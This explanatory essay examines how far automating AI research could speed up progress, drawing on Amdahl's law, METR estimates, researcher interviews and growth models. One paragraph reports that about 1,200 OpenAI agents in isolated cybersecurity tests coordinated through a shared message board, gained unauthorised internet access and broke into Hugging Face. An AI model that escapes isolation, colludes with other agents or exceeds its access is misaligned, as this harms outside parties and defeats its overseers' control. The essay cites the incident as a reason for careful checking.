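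The employees themselves gave far higher estimates in informal polls in October, putting their productivity with the newest internal model at around 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express reports this figure as the average, while Infobae reports it as the maximum. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

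If AI really made the staff 12 times as productive and overall progress 1.72 times as fast, Amdahl's formula would give an automated share of 46 percent. A large bottleneck would then lie outside the work that AI speeds up. If AI made the staff only twice as productive, the same overall speedup would imply a share of 84 percent. Most of the company's research would already benefit from AI, and employees would be greatly overestimating their gains. The published figures are not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth. Progress also depends on computing power and data, so neither share directly measures how people spend their time.

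The 1.9 may also misstate progress. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in other work, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the current speedup is 1.3 to 3. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

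Even so, the result is higher than some well-informed people expected. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Anthropic's estimates, published with two recent models, were at least 1.5 and about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

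### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much each improvement in AI must speed up research for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. It measures AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The paper estimates that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. The acceleration therefore continues only if a 6.5-point gain increases research effort at least 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

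The paper estimates the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is roughly equal to a 9 percent gain compounded over 16 points. By this estimate, the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

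The fourfold figure is another self-report and, according to the paper, very likely too high. Research also needs computing power, so making employees four times as productive increases total research effort less than fourfold. Both points suggest that the true gain was below 9 percent. However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point may have grown since then.

The 12-fold estimate in Anthropic's latest polls was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the two models were less than four or five points apart on the index, a real doubling of research effort between them would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But METR's doubts about the polls apply here too, and small changes in how employees answer could move the result across that threshold.

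Even if the feedback were strong enough now, it could weaken again. The paper describes growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of model development until another part limits overall progress. Progress would look unusually fast during a spurt and then slow down.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

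## Where does the comparison between chip design and AI research hold and fail?

Amdahl's law applies to both chip design and AI research, but the maximum overall speedup it allows can be very different. Some features of AI research raise that limit compared with chip design, while others lower it.

### Can automation spread to the remaining stages?

Logic synthesis tools have become much better at turning RTL into gates over forty years, but improving them will never automate the decision about what a chip should do. Engineers had to invent another kind of program to automate another stage.

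A general AI system that writes code can also read papers, propose experiments and interpret results, so a better model may take over parts of several stages at once. This loosens the bound, because the automated share can keep rising. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work well.

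The stages of AI research that people still do themselves may also be short. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. They expected AI to automate coding and debugging before it could form hypotheses or interpret results. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow work. Six called planning extremely important, but it seemed to take little of their time. If a researcher spends one day in twenty choosing what to do, the work as a whole can go at most 20 times faster, however much AI speeds up the rest. In chip design, by contrast, verification alone takes about half of project time.

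A short stage can still matter a great deal, since a badly chosen topic can waste the whole project. Four of Owen's interviewees also said that someone would have to inspect the work of an unreliable AI. Two thought that researchers need to know how an experiment was built to understand its results. Both kinds of work would remain even if AI wrote all the code.

Two of the eight predicted that agents would implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Agents did this just two years later in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, but the agents' papers were rejected for poor judgment.

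Judgment may remain a human task for a long time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student argued that a few ideas matter far more than the rest and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them. This may be especially hard for models because they tend to learn what is typical in their data.

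Unclear goals cause a similar problem. If a company wants a model to be "more helpful", someone has to decide what counts as helpful before a program can score the result, much as someone has to interpret "preserve throughput" in a request to change a circuit.

The evidence on judgment is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, so even this supposedly easier work is not fully automated. It is reasonable to expect judgment to be automated late, but there is little evidence that it never will be.

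### Training runs instead of factories

AI software doesn't need a factory, so a company can use a better AI system for further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. A chip team has to wait about 12 weeks or more for fabrication after each tape-out. AI software research has no such wait, which loosens the limit that Amdahl's law puts on its overall speedup.

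But training a new frontier model can take three months or more, about as long as fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027, at which point longer runs would no longer make economic sense.

Training is more flexible than fabrication. Developers can test a partly trained model and stop the run if it is going badly, and they can improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch. They can also find more efficient training methods. A method that needs half as much computing to reach the same ability cuts a three-month run to six weeks on the same chips.

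So far, AI companies have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models, just as chip companies used better tools to design larger chips. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software halves the computing needed for a given ability every 4.5 months, or more than a sixfold gain each year, yet training runs still became longer. The training delay is partly a choice, because an AI company that cared more about speed could use shorter runs.

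### Scarce computing power

Most ideas in AI research need experiments, which take time and computing power. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies estimated how much the need for experiments would limit progress. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills who thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. Computing power for experiments would grow at its usual pace, and the copies would run on additional chips.

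| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 for the next 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for 3 years' worth, about 3 for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 years' worth |

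Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power, so more labour would not help enormously.

By Amdahl's formula, if thinking becomes 30 times as fast and experiments take as long as before, these estimates imply different shares of research time now spent thinking. A threefold overall speedup implies 69 percent. A twentyfold speedup implies 98 percent, which is implausible if experiments are waiting for chips. Researcher 3 estimated a twentyfold speedup by expecting AI to shorten the experiments too. Researcher 3 expected experiments to run ten times as fast at smaller scales, and better use of people and chips to speed up whole projects by a factor of 10 to 100. Researcher 5 expected gains of only 15 to 20 percent from smaller experiments and 5 percent from better use of resources. The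 two therefore disagreed mainly about how much time and computing researchers now waste.

These five people came from the interviewers' professional networks and probably expect faster progress than most researchers do. However, computing power also came up as a constraint in 11 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, while data came up in five.

AI systems that do research would also need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to one working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the number could be ten times higher or lower. They assume that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's systems. A company would also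 have to stop using many of these chips to serve paying customers.

In Tadepalli's model, total research capacity can't exceed the human labour plus the AI labour, however many kinds of task AI can do. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 500 more, its capacity can grow by at most half. In chip design, logic synthesis needed little computing compared with the months of human work it saved. The need for scarce chips therefore limits AI research more tightly than chip design.

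### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough chips, millions of AI researchers may not find enough useful work to do at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models don't include this limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are.

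One reason to doubt this is that some steps have to wait for earlier ones. A training run adjusts a model many thousands of times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs side by side, but the adjustments within each run still have to happen in order. Faster chips or better methods can reduce the time this sequence takes.

Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Suppose there are 100 promising ideas and each AI researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will test about 63 different ideas, and a thousand will test nearly all 100, which is only 1.6 times as many. With perfect coordination, a hundred researchers could test every idea, and the other 900 would have nothing to do until the results led to new ones.

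AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and all of them can share code and experimental records without any training. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so a hundred of them may overlook the same solution. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

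How much this slows progress depends on how quickly the methods for dividing and combining work improve. If they improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly than research labour grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, though more slowly. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

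Trammell thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so past growth rates can't show which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* reports a similar experiment with simpler tasks.

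Chip companies met this limit on a much smaller scale when they hired more verification engineers. Coordination is easier in AI research, which loosens the limit at first, but the limit could become much tighter if the number of AI researchers grows into the millions.

### Checking without an exact reference

A new training method has no exact reference like the RTL in equivalence checking, so researchers train models with the old and new methods and compare the results, which vary by chance.

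Suppose a new method improves a test score by one point on average, but scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point. If researchers run each method once, the worse method will get the higher score 24 percent of the time. Four runs of each method reduce this to 8 percent, and sixteen to about 0.2 percent. An AI that invents methods instantly would still need those 32 runs to be nearly sure that this one works.

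Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training with human feedback may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4. The transformer, the design behind most language models, also gives much larger gains at large scale than at small. A lab that tests ideas only on small models could therefore reject some of its best ideas.

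Researchers can often predict the performance of large models from a series of smaller ones, and AI might get better at this. But Chan and colleagues think there is too little evidence to settle whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, a question Whitfill and Wu left open.

Results in AI research are harder to check than those of logic synthesis, so Amdahl's law sets a lower limit on the speedup from automation. Chip architecture is arguably a closer match for AI research. AI researchers have an advantage over chip architects, who rarely get to compare two finished designs, because a laboratory can train two small models and compare them the same week.

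Some AI work is also easy to check automatically. In mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and learn from those that a program accepts, which reduces the need for human data. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought a model that could reliably judge its own answers would remove human time as a major constraint.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Correcting a chip may take a respin, but if a software change makes an AI model worse, developers can usually restore the previous version within hours. So skipping a check can save time on average, as it can with FPGAs. Developers can then try more changes, which loosens Amdahl's law's limit on the overall speedup.

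Some software mistakes take much longer to correct. If developers discover a flaw only after a three-month training run, they may have to repeat the run. A model that helps build its successor could also pass on an unnoticed fault.

Other mistakes harm people outside the company. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other. They set up a shared message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. OpenAI could fix its own systems but not undo the break-in. The risk of such incidents is a reason to check AI agents carefully before running them, even if their code is easy to change.

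### When the product is the researcher

Faster chips don't make engineers think faster, but a better AI system may improve the researcher itself, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the chips they design. This difference could loosen the bound from Amdahl's law more than any other.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if AI did all the research. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Their model is

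d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

They take average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from Ho and Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

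The calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it assumes that AI has already taken over every task. The estimates are also uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90 percent range includes values at which progress would slow down instead.

A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they sometimes repeat each other's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain credited to researchers may have come from more chips, because computing power grew along with research labour during the period studied. However, most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true return could be higher.

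Over longer periods, AI research also faces a hardware delay. An AI company can improve its software for months using the chips it already has, but adding many more requires chip factories, power and data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a company's computing power probably adds about a year to the lead time. A trillion-dollar cluster expected around 2030 on current trends would then arrive around 2035.

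Chip design and fabrication are therefore also slow stages of AI research. One of Forethought's interviewees expected a company with abundant AI labour to use much of it to get more computing power. AI might help by designing better chips or automating factories, but those improvements would take longer than software changes to affect research.

### What experts disagreed about

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research. The participants included Newman and Greenblatt, who had argued over AI 2027 a few months earlier. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways participants thought automation might develop.

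In an explosion, AI takes over increasing amounts of the work, and faster progress soon removes each remaining bottleneck. Productivity might rise by 20 percent at first, then 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold. In a fizzle, AI also does more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep progress accelerating.

In the Amdahl's law model, AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot do other necessary work, such as developing new research programmes or operating data centres. People stay closely involved, and progress remains manageable. In the expanding pie model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. The history of chip design fits both models, because verification remained slow and chips with many processor cores created a lot of new software work.

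Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the question soon, because each side can explain away results that don't fit. For example, AI models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, which some people could see as a sign of limited general intelligence and others as a software problem that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and score.

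Where people work also seems to affect what they expect. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies have to impress investors.

The workshop participants still agreed that better data would help. The table lists some of the observations they proposed and shows which ones Toner and colleagues mark as especially valuable or feasible to collect now.

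| Observation | What it could show | Especially valuable | Especially feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks that AI can complete | Whether AI is getting closer to projects that take people months | Yes | Yes |
| Success on messy tasks with unclear goals | Whether progress extends beyond tasks that are easy to score | Yes | – |
| Ability to learn new facts and skills while working | Whether AI can build up experience as people do | Yes | – |
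| Size and difficulty of tasks that companies give to AI | How much real research AI does | Yes | – |
| Pace of AI research, such as how fast the computing needed for a given result falls | Whether automation is speeding up progress | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' impressions | Which work still needs people | Yes | Yes |
| New kinds of work that people take on | Whether the expanding pie model fits | – | – |

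The pace of research is the most direct sign of acceleration, but companies would have to separate the effect of automation from the effect of more chips. Researchers' impressions are easy to collect but can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial with software developers showed.

Toner and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy, and warn that evidence of progress on the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before AI research is fully automated.
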